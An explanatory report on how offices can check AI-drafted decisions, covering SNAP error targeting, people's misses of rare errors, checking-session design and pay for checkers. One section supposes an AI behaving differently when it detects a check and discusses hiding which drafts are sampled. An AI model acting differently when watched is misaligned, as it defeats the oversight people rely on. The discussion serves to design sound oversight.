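The best available comparison of ways to target checks comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Under a 2025 law, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay for part of those benefits. States can avoid this by having experienced staff check cases before the money goes out, but they can't check every detail of every case.

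*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of choosing what to check, using the errors that auditors found in real cases. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search the riskiest. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In combined review, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

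Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below it. Risk-based review brought 25 below it, and combined review brought 26. AI flags did worst because the simulated AI couldn't flag anything that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In California, the flags were enough, and risk-based review took about ten times as much staff time. Massachusetts was still above 6% after staff had checked every flagged case. Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review typically took about seven times as much staff time as combined review.

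Chohlas-Wood did not test an AI on real case files. He assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be right. He also assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. If searching also succeeds 80% of the time, the sevenfold difference in cost falls to 2.8-fold. Depending on which kinds of error the AI is assumed to detect, flags alone bring 14 to 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. Combined review usually cost less than risk-based review in every variation he tried, so that finding is more trustworthy than the exact ratio.

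In the claims office, errors are so rare that most AI flags would be false. If an AI reviewer flagged eight of the month's ten errors and 1% of the correct drafts, only about one flag in 14 would be real. But people could check all 108 flags in nine hours. If they confirmed 80% of the real errors among those flags, they would catch about as many errors as the team catches by reading every draft, which takes 833 hours. This is a strong argument for using AI flags to choose which drafts to check, provided the reviewer is this good and people don't start dismissing its flags because most are false.

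But the office would still need to search some drafts without flags, and the unflagged parts of some drafts with flags. In the main simulation, reviewers did no further searching once a case had a flag, which is one reason the District of Columbia stayed above 6%. When they also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost.

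SNAP's targeting also depends on random checks. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine their files and interview them again. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on earlier samples and used a later one to measure what each kind of review would achieve. If auditors had checked only suspicious cases, he would have had no sound way to estimate how many errors remained in the rest.

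### When errors depend on being checked

All sampling depends on the assumption that selecting an output for checking doesn't change how likely it is to be wrong. In a factory this is usually safe, because an inspector's choice of bolt doesn't affect how the machine makes it. In an office the assumption can fail by accident. If the system marks a claim for review before the AI drafts the decision, the mark may end up in the AI's instructions and lead to a more careful draft. A colleague who sees the mark may also tidy the draft before the checker opens it.

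It could also fail because the AI behaves differently when it detects a check. Recent models recognise tests more often than earlier ones did. This doesn't show that they make more errors when they think nobody is checking, but an office can't rule that out if it examines only outputs that the AI could tell would be checked.

Statisticians worked out long ago how much damage such dependence could do. Dodge's ceiling on escaped errors requires a constant error rate and errors that occur independently of one another. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without these conditions, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives it as

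$$\frac{1/f-1}{1/f+i}$$

and describes the worst case as an "evil demon" who knows whether the inspectors are sampling or checking everything. The demon makes only good items during full checking and only bad ones during sampling. With a checking rate of 2% and a clearance run of 500, an average of 49 bad items escape before an inspector picks one, and then 500 good items follow. That makes 49 in 550, or 8.9%, which is about 21 times the ceiling for a stable process. Few real systems would behave like this, but the calculation shows how much the usual guarantee depends on the errors not responding to the inspection.

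Even this demon can't tell which items the inspectors will pick during sampling. If it could, it would make those items good and all the others bad, and the inspectors would find no defects. The office should therefore choose drafts for checking only after they are finished. The system stores each finished draft so that neither the AI nor the staff can change it, then draws a random number to decide whether a person will check it. It holds the letter until the draw and any check are complete. Picking every 50th draft is easier, but anyone who counts the drafts can predict which one will be checked next. The AI also shouldn't receive any sign of whether the office is sampling or checking everything, such as a change in its instructions.

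## Running a checking session so that rare errors are seen

The calculations so far have kept the claims office's detection rate at 60% however rare the errors were. In practice the rate would probably fall as errors became rarer. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and most attempts to remove this low-prevalence effect have failed. Nearly all of this research is about searching pictures, so an office that checks documents has to judge how much of it applies.

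### How much more people miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the effect in 2005. Their volunteers searched pictures loosely resembling airport X-rays and missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same when people looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. People missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures had one. They missed 31% when only 2% did, even though the researchers had warned them that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically.

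The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe describes two more realistic tests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. In the first, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 among 1,000. In the second, Wolfe and his colleagues slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of a Boston breast-screening service, at one or two a week. The service's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, while a group who read all 100 cases in a single session missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the single-session group was reading for a study rather than during a clinic day.

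Training doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which newly trained airport screeners also missed them. When Caruso and colleagues pooled the published experiments, they found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

Most of these experiments made targets appear in 1% to 5% of pictures, which is still far more often than errors appear in the claims office. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied rarer targets using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. According to the Association for Psychological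 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These were people playing a game, and some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

Performance in the game depended on how often each item appeared, and a single kind of claims error is rarer than errors as a whole. If one of the ten errors each month is a misread flood exclusion, a checker who reads 2,000 drafts a month will see one about every five months.

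### Why people miss rare targets

The best-supported explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, so they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which about half the pictures had a target and searches in which targets were rarer. The criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rarer, a very large shift, while sensitivity hardly changed. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, so the average may be somewhat too high, but there is little doubt about the direction.

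In the claims office, this would mean a checker notices something odd about a draft but lets it go. That can be sensible when errors are rare, unless a missed error does a great deal of harm.

People may also stop looking too soon. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which the share of bags with a threat slowly rose and fell over 1,000 trials. The searchers' criterion for reporting a threat changed with that share, and they took less time to call a bag safe when threats were rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. But making people slow down hasn't solved the problem in experiments, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that stopping too soon is the explanation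 for moving displays.

Sometimes people see a target but press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. With corrections, these people missed only 10% of the rarest tools, the same share as when tools appeared in 10% of pictures. They had seen many of the tools but had answered too fast, typically in under three seconds. Allowing corrections seems to work only for easy searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which it didn't remove the effect of rarity in harder searches. A checker who spends five minutes on a claim should make fewer of these mistakes, but one who approves drafts every few seconds could make many.

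Finally, attention may go to the wrong place. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into one set of scans, and only four radiologists reported it. Similarly, a claims checker who is used to finding wrong sums may go straight to the figures and never reread the exclusion.

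These explanations can all be true at once. In eye-tracking studies, radiologists' misses have traditionally fallen into three groups of roughly equal size: targets they never looked at, targets they glanced at, and targets they studied but didn't report. An office can roughly sort missed planted errors the same way. If the checker never opened the document that exposed the error, a stricter criterion for reporting errors can't explain the miss.

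### What feedback does

When targets are rare, telling people after every answer whether they were right seems to make them more likely to miss targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion (how much evidence people need before they report a target) shifted by almost one standard deviation more in experiments with feedback after every picture than in those with none. The estimate is imprecise (0.1 to 1.9), and it compares different studies, which may have differed in other ways. But experiments that varied the feedback directly had similar results. In tests of face matching and of spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. In a test of identifying abnormal blood cells, this was true of experts as well as novices.

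The likely reason is that nearly all the feedback confirms there was nothing to find, so searchers learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, they have to guess how common targets are, and they may suspect they have missed some.

The claims office gives its checkers no feedback on the drafts they pass, because nobody knows which of those were wrong. But somebody reviews every flag, and about 17 times out of 18 the checker hears that the AI was right. If feedback works in the office as it does in the laboratory, these corrections will make checkers less willing to flag drafts.

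Checkers need to learn which of their flags were mistaken, so the office can't keep the results to itself. It could report false alarms together once a month, with the reasons, and report confirmed errors and missed planted errors straight away. Caruso and colleagues found no extra shift when people received summaries after a block of trials, though all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. They also describe an experiment on mammograms in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual effect and made people too ready to report cancer. An office shouldn't lie to its staff about how much they miss, but it can use planted errors to tell them truthfully about misses they would otherwise never hear of.

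### Making errors less rare

If checkers miss errors because errors are rare, the obvious remedy is to show them more errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and his colleagues tried in 2007, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare targets.

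In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 X-rayed bags, of which 2% contained a threat, and got no feedback. Among these the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags in which half had a threat, and told people after each bag whether they were right. People then missed no larger a share of threats in the 1,000 bags than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (their ability to tell bags with threats from bags without) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly loosened their criterion for reporting a threat. In later studies of newly trained airport screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells, bursts also improved sensitivity.

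The benefit wears off within a few dozen pictures, which take a few minutes to view. Nobody has established whether it would last for a few dozen claims, which take hours to read, or only for a few minutes. A burst of the original size, forty drafts, would also take more than three hours, as long as each checker spends on random checks in a month.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the session instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes. One in ten of the 250 ordinary pictures had a T. About half the students also saw 50 extra pictures scattered among the ordinary ones, and all 50 had a T. The rest saw their 50 extra pictures in a single burst, and only half of those had a T. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary pictures by about the same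 amount.

The next experiment is more important for anyone who plants errors. In it, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. The more often they planted a kind, the more students improved at finding it. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. With planted targets, people examined about as many items as before but looked first at items resembling the more frequently planted kind. Misses in which they never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. This fits the attention explanation better than the stricter-criterion explanation, although false alarms were too rare for Becker and colleagues to measure the criterion properly.

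Planted targets also helped when people got no feedback on whether they had found them, so most of the benefit probably came from making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it someone who misses a planted target learns nothing from the miss.

An office that plants only wrong sums may therefore train its checkers to find only wrong sums. Its measured detection rate would rise while misread exclusions got through as often as before. This is another reason to plant every kind of error that matters. The 22 planted errors a month that would let the office measure its team may not bring a large benefit, because in a queue of 200 real drafts they make up only about one draft in ten. Becker and colleagues planted a target in one picture in six in their first experiment and one in four in their second.

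Chen and Howe compared planted cases with double reading, in which two people read each case and a third settles disagreements. They kept the workload the same. For double reading, two volunteers searched every picture. For planted cases, one volunteer searched each picture and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of pictures with a target from 4% to 44%. In the first of two experiments, people with planted targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to answer "absent", compared with 13.5 seconds for people without them. In the second, which used blobs that looked like tumours, planted targets increased both catches and false alarms, but sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Their experiments were small, with only seven pairs of first readers in each.

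Planting errors may be worthwhile even if it only loosens the checkers' criterion. Suppose the office's checkers keep the same sensitivity but accept a false alarm rate of 2% instead of 1%. Under the bell-curve model, their detection rate rises from 60% to 70%. If they read all 10,000 drafts, they catch one more error a month and raise about 100 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes half an hour to settle, the extra catch takes 50 hours, about a third of the average time the office spends on each of the other six. For a hospital, loosening the criterion is a much harder choice, because 100 more false alarms could mean 100 frightened patients and some unnecessary biopsies.

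### When a second reader helps

If two checkers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reading adds nothing. Research on rare targets doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which double reading did reduce misses.

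The office can test whether two checkers tend to miss the same errors by giving both the same planted errors and hiding each checker's verdicts from the other. If each catches 60 of 100, both would miss about 16 if their misses were unrelated, and 40 if they missed exactly the same errors.

Reading all 500 refusals a second time would take 42 hours a month. On average, the first reader misses 1.6 of the four wrong refusals. If the two readers' misses are unrelated, the second reader catches almost one of those, which works out to about 43 hours per error caught. If catching a wrong refusal saves 50 hours, as in the earlier example, the second reading is barely worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if the second reader catches fewer than about half of the errors the first one missed. A second reader is easier to justify for very large payments, where a missed error costs far more.

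### How long people can keep checking

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from vigilance research, which began with people watching or listening for an occasional faint signal. Wolfe points out that the signals in those older studies were brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader has finished with it. A draft decision also stays in view, so a distracted claims checker can reread the paragraph, at least if they notice that they were distracted.

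The half-hour limit is therefore a cautious starting point for claims work, not a rule. Even airport researchers have questioned fixed limits. The dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a study with a 60-minute screening task, and a four-month field study of how time on task affects screeners.

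An office can study its own sessions in a similar way by recording how far into a session each planted error appeared. Suppose checkers catch 70% of planted errors in the first half of a session and 50% in the second. With 22 planted errors a month, the office would need about eight months for a good chance of detecting even this large a difference. In the meantime, short sessions are easy to arrange if checkers read only the 200 random drafts, because each checker spends about three and a half hours a month on them, which can be split into sessions of half an hour or so. Breaks matter more in an office where people read everything, because each checker there has 167 hours of reading a month.

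### When an AI helps the checker

AI assistance is one possible way to keep people's attention on the right things. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of assistance on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters and took the most common answer of three raters as the human verdict.

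In one method, a Claude Sonnet model gave up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and with no preferred answer marked. In the other, a Gemini model split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. The table compares raters with and without this help, separately for questions the same model got right and wrong when answering alone.

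| Raters' accuracy | With candidate answers | With the task split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the AI got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On two of the datasets, when the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% and 16% of the raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one. With the other method, the AI often left people little to do. For example, it had filled in 96% of the parts on questions about cultural knowledge.

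This is especially a problem for an office whose AI is nearly always right. Help that makes checkers agree with correct drafts more often can reduce false alarms, but the office pays checkers to catch wrong drafts. If the claims office's detection rate fell in the same proportion as with the candidate answers, it would drop from 60% to about 34%.

The size of the fall may be different in the office. Shi and colleagues made observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. They also chose questions that were hard for models, and Sonnet got about a third of them wrong, while only one draft in 1,000 is wrong in the office. Each kind of help used a different model, so the results don't show which kind is worse.

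The study also gives a reason to keep people involved. People's errors overlapped less with a model's errors (a correlation of 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). On 12.7% of all questions, people working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78%, against about 65% for Sonnet alone. But the researchers found no dependable way to know. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, and even with the best selection rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

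Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. They didn't test this, but it follows from their results, since a person who has already written down a different answer has to notice the disagreement. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without a verdict. In the claims office, an AI could point the checker to the relevant clause and photograph without giving a conclusion.

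### From pictures to documents

The finding that people adopt a stricter criterion seems the most likely to hold for claims and code, because it depends on what people expect and not on anything special about pictures. It has also appeared in tasks as different as matching faces and judging road scenes. Slips of the hand are the least likely to matter, except where people approve things very quickly. The findings on attention are harder to apply, because a T looks different from an L, but an omission from a draft leaves nothing unusual to see on the page. It is unclear whether having seen other omissions helps a checker notice the next one.

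Rarity may have a smaller effect in slow, careful work. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and that a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Later results from the Boston clinic make that less reassuring. *Looks Fine to Me* also showed that people miss errors even when they aren't rare.

None of these studies had people check long documents in which one in 1,000 was wrong. An office that adopts the remedies is therefore testing them, and it should arrange the work so that it can tell whether they help.

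### A session plan for the claims office

This plan assumes that each month the office checks 200 random drafts, all the refusals and another 100 targeted drafts, or about 790 drafts after allowing for overlap. It also adds 22 planted errors. We assume that recording a judgement first adds five minutes per draft. Including the warm-up exercises, the plan takes about 108 hours a month, or five hours a week for each checker.

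1. Keep sessions to about 45 minutes, or six drafts, and follow each with a break or different work. Don't set a target for drafts per hour.
2. Start the week with a 20-minute warm-up on four closed claims. Vary how many are wrong, show the answer after each one, and change the kinds of error from week to week, with extra practice on the rarest. Keep the results out of the measured detection rate, because checkers know that this is an exercise.
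3. For half the drafts, chosen by chance, show the claim, the policy and the photographs first and hide the AI's decision. The checker records whether to pay, pay in part or refuse, which clause decides it and roughly how much is due. Only then does the system show the draft.
4. If an AI reviewer also reads the drafts, show its flags only after the checker has recorded a verdict on the draft. Keep both verdicts, so that the office can see how often people change their minds and whether they were right to.
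5. Have checkers finish reading a draft after they find an error. Radiologists who find one abnormality become more likely to miss a second, and the same could happen with a letter that has two mistakes.
6. Hold the letters until the end of the session and let checkers reopen any draft they have passed. This costs almost nothing and catches slips.
7. Tell checkers at once about confirmed errors and planted errors they missed. Report false alarms once a month, with reasons.
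8. Where a second person reads a draft, hide the first person's verdict until both have recorded their own.
9. After eight months, compare how many planted errors checkers caught with and without a judgement recorded first. Because chance decided which drafts got which treatment, a clear difference is good evidence of whether the extra five minutes are worth paying for. Make the same comparison between the first and second halves of sessions before changing their length.

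## Giving checkers a reason to make the effort

Good session design only helps checkers who are trying. Suppose the claims office pays one dollar for every correct decision. A checker who reads 2,000 drafts a month, two of them wrong, and catches 60% of errors earns 1,999.20 dollars on average. A checker who approves all 2,000 unread earns 1,998 dollars, which is only 1.20 dollars less for the month.

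The more reliable an AI is, the less often careful checking changes the result, so pay that depends on results must rise as the AI improves to keep people checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, they expect three responses from firms, even where a person and an AI together would do best. A firm may limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

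Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, predict instead that AI may lead firms to switch to low-paid jobs that ask for little effort, even where careful jobs would create more value. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, so a firm has to pay a larger premium for care. In the claims office, a clerk in such a low-effort job would click "approve".

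### Would a worse AI help?

There is some evidence that people try harder with a weaker AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 resumes. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically pick the candidate it recommended. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an economic model in which improving the AI can hurt a firm because people put in less effort in response.

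This is a poor option for the claims office. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors a month. Checkers would have to catch 90 of them just to match the present AI with no checking. To match the present AI with checkers who catch 60% of its errors, they would have to catch 96, which people rarely manage.

Looking for an AI with predictable weak spots makes more sense, because people can then concentrate on the work where it tends to fail. Bastani and Cachon also favour this approach. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a related idea from the economist Alex Moehring, that a slightly weaker AI can be a better partner if it was trained on information the person doesn't already have.

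### What effort costs under accuracy pay

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) work out how much a firm must pay checkers to make an effort. In their model, a checker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which the firm can't see. Effort costs the checker c(e), and each additional unit costs at least as much as the last. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the checker catches an error with probability q(e), so the final decision is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

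In the simplest case, q(e) = e, so effort is the same thing as the detection rate, and c(e) = e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct decision, the checker's expected gain per draft is

$$R(1-p+pe)-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

Extra effort raises the checker's expected pay at the rate Rp and has a marginal cost of e, so the checker stops adding effort when e = Rp. To get e = 0.6 when p is 0.001, the employer has to pay 600 units for each correct decision, although the effort costs the checker only 0.18 units. A checker who makes no effort still collects 599.40 units per decision on average, so almost all the money rewards the checker for the AI's accuracy.

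The same holds for any pay that rises linearly with accuracy. If the checker values each extra dollar equally, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the employer wants.

A firm might hope to do better with a curved pay scale that rises steeply near perfect accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that this lowers the cost but doesn't remove the problem. To keep people working at every error rate, pay at an accuracy of x must rise with a slope of at least C/(1 − x), and adding up those slopes gives a logarithm:

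$$E[W] \ge \mu^{-1}\!\left(C\log\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

Here E[W] is expected pay, and μ describes how much the checker values money, so μ<sup>−1</sup> converts that value back into money. This bound also grows without limit, but very slowly. In the simple case with e = 0.6, C is 0.24, and each tenfold improvement in the AI adds about 0.55 units per draft to the bound.

| Error rate | Reward per correct decision, straight-line pay | Least expected pay per draft, any one accuracy rule for all error rates | Expected bonus per draft, 5% planted errors |
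|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 12 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 1.11 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 1.66 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 2.21 | 0.36 |

The logarithmic bound also depends on using the same pay rule at every error rate. An office that knows its AI is wrong on one draft in 1,000 could pay the checker 895 units for each batch of 1,000 decisions without an error, and nothing otherwise. In the simple case, the checker would again choose e = 0.6, and the office would expect to pay only 0.60 units per draft.

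Accuracy pay is hard to put into practice because the office must find out which of the released decisions were wrong. If it could do that easily, it would hardly need checkers. A lazy checker would also win the batch prize 37% of the time.

### Paying for planted errors

Both bounds apply to pay that depends only on whether the final decision is right. The office could instead pay checkers 600 units for each real error they catch. This also produces e = 0.6, and it costs an average of just 0.36 per draft because the office seldom pays the reward. But if the office checks only 200 drafts a month, each checker would collect the reward about once in three and a half years, which seems unlikely to make anyone read more carefully from day to day.

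Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each planted error caught, which makes the reward smaller and much more frequent. If a share ρ of the drafts contains planted errors and the bonus is b, the checker's expected gain per draft is ρbe − e²/2, so the checker chooses

$$e = \rho b$$

The checker's effort, e, no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a bonus of 12 units gives e = 0.6, and the bonuses have an expected cost of 0.05 × 12 × 0.6 = 0.36 units per draft. For other cost and detection curves, the checker raises effort until ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e), where q′ and c′ are the slopes of the detection and cost curves.

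In the simple case, the expected cost per draft is e², whatever the share of planted errors. Planting fewer errors means each bonus has to be larger. In the session plan, 22 planted errors among about 790 real drafts make up 2.7% of the total, so the bonus would have to be about 22 units.

Paying the same bonus for catching real errors would add less than 0.01 units per draft at 5% planted errors. This seems well worth doing, since checkers who are paid for spotting a planted error but get nothing for saving a customer from a wrongful refusal will conclude that the office values finding planted errors more than real ones.

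The office should also decide at random, for each draft, whether to plant an error, as the model assumes. If checkers know that exactly 22 errors are planted each month and hear about each one straight away, they can relax after the 22nd.

### Can checkers spot the planted errors?

The scheme fails if checkers can tell which drafts are planted before making any effort, because they will work only on those. Imperfect disguise does less damage. Yin and colleagues show that effort depends on how likely the checker thinks it is that an ordinary-looking draft is planted. If clumsy planting lowers that belief from 5% to 2.5%, a bonus of 12 produces an effort of 0.3 on real drafts instead of 0.6.

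Checkers would look harder at drafts that seemed planted, so the measured detection rate could rise while the real one fell, and the office might not notice.

### Do people respond to money this way?

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers. In one simulation, the workers' effort was between a quarter and three-quarters of what the employer had planned for. The scheme still beat the alternatives, but an office that wanted a detection rate of 60% and got half the planned effort would have a rate of 30%.

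The simple case also assumes that the first bit of effort has no cost. In a real office, the checker has to open the policy and find the clause before they can catch a misread exclusion. If this work added 0.1e to the cost of effort, then with 5% planted errors, any bonus below 2 units would have no effect.

Experiments with people are less encouraging than the simulations. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to check facts in AI-written sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Without AI help, raters offered the bonus were 68.9% accurate and the others were 67.3% accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the sentences the AI fact-checker had got wrong, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference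 that only just passes the usual test of significance.

The bonus didn't stop raters from following the AI when it gave a wrong verdict and showed its reasoning. The 80% target may also have seemed out of reach to raters who averaged 67%. A bonus for each error caught avoids that problem because raters can earn it without reaching a target.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, found a larger response, though not always the intended one. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion for each. One group earned six pence for any correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. A third earned three pence, plus six more for solving it themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

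| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| "Solved" it but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

When every image came with a bonus, many participants apparently clicked "solve", entered the AI's answer and collected the money, and some of them said so. The targeted bonus worked better, but participants who were offered it reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer images.

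For the claims office, this is a warning against paying people for looking independent, for example by rewarding each judgement they record before seeing the AI's draft. People can't game a bonus for catching planted errors in the same way, because agreeing with a wrong draft never earns it.

### Would a bonus breed false alarms?

The bonus can be gamed in a different way. In the model, checkers either catch an error or accept the draft, so there are no false alarms. But in a real office, someone could flag every draft and claim every bonus, earning 0.6 units per draft with no effort. An honest checker would earn 0.36 in bonuses, minus 0.18 for effort, leaving 0.18.

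One remedy is to charge checkers for false alarms. Without a charge, a checker does best by flagging everything. We can estimate the effect of a charge by putting the checker's own gains and losses into the formula for the best threshold. With 5% planted errors and a bonus of 12, a charge of about nine units per false alarm would lead to the present 60% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate. A charge of about 4.5 units would raise detection to 70% and false alarms to 2%.

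Fining checkers for honest doubts is likely to cause resentment, and the office would have to guess how large the fine should be. Paying only when the checker names the actual fault is simpler. A checker who flags drafts at random would then have to invent a fault for each one, and would nearly always be wrong.

### How often people approve

The best field data on approval come from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere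 else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as users gain experience.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect checker would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were checking carefully, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

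These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and nobody had told them what the study was measuring. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with automated checks. Even so, 5% is a very low detection rate for a danger that was meant to be obvious.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They probably rejected some because they preferred another approach, not because the plan was wrong. But a plan comes up less often than a command and affects everything that follows, so users have a reason to read it, while approving a command mainly gets rid of an interruption. An office that can ask for fewer, more important approvals should probably do so before it spends money on bonuses.

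### Time, targets and blame

A bonus cannot give checkers more time. *Flow-by-Flow* argues, in discussing the contracting paradox, that even motivated supervisors have a limited capacity to check. On the detection curve from search theory, reading for two minutes instead of five cuts the share of errors caught from 63% to 33%. If the office sets a target that leaves two minutes per draft, a larger bonus will mostly frustrate checkers.

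Output targets can also discourage flagging. Suppose each checker must finish 12 drafts an hour, and writing up a flag takes 20 minutes. Every flag then puts the checker four drafts behind. When everyone reads real drafts only, the team raises nearly 18 flags for each real error, so it loses about six hours of output per catch. The quickest way to meet the target is to stop flagging. The office can avoid this by counting time spent on flags as work done, or by having no output target.

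*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the wider mismatch between what a worker gains from checking and what the institution gains. In the model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. An error may harm the institution a great deal but the worker very little, and a rational worker will then check too little or not at all. A slight difference in ability can determine whether a worker does the task by hand or leaves it all to the AI.

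By the office's break-even calculation, a purely selfish checker would check the work only if catching an error were worth at least 83 hours of their own time. Most checkers aren't purely selfish, and many would read carefully out of professional pride, but the office shouldn't leave them worse off for doing so.

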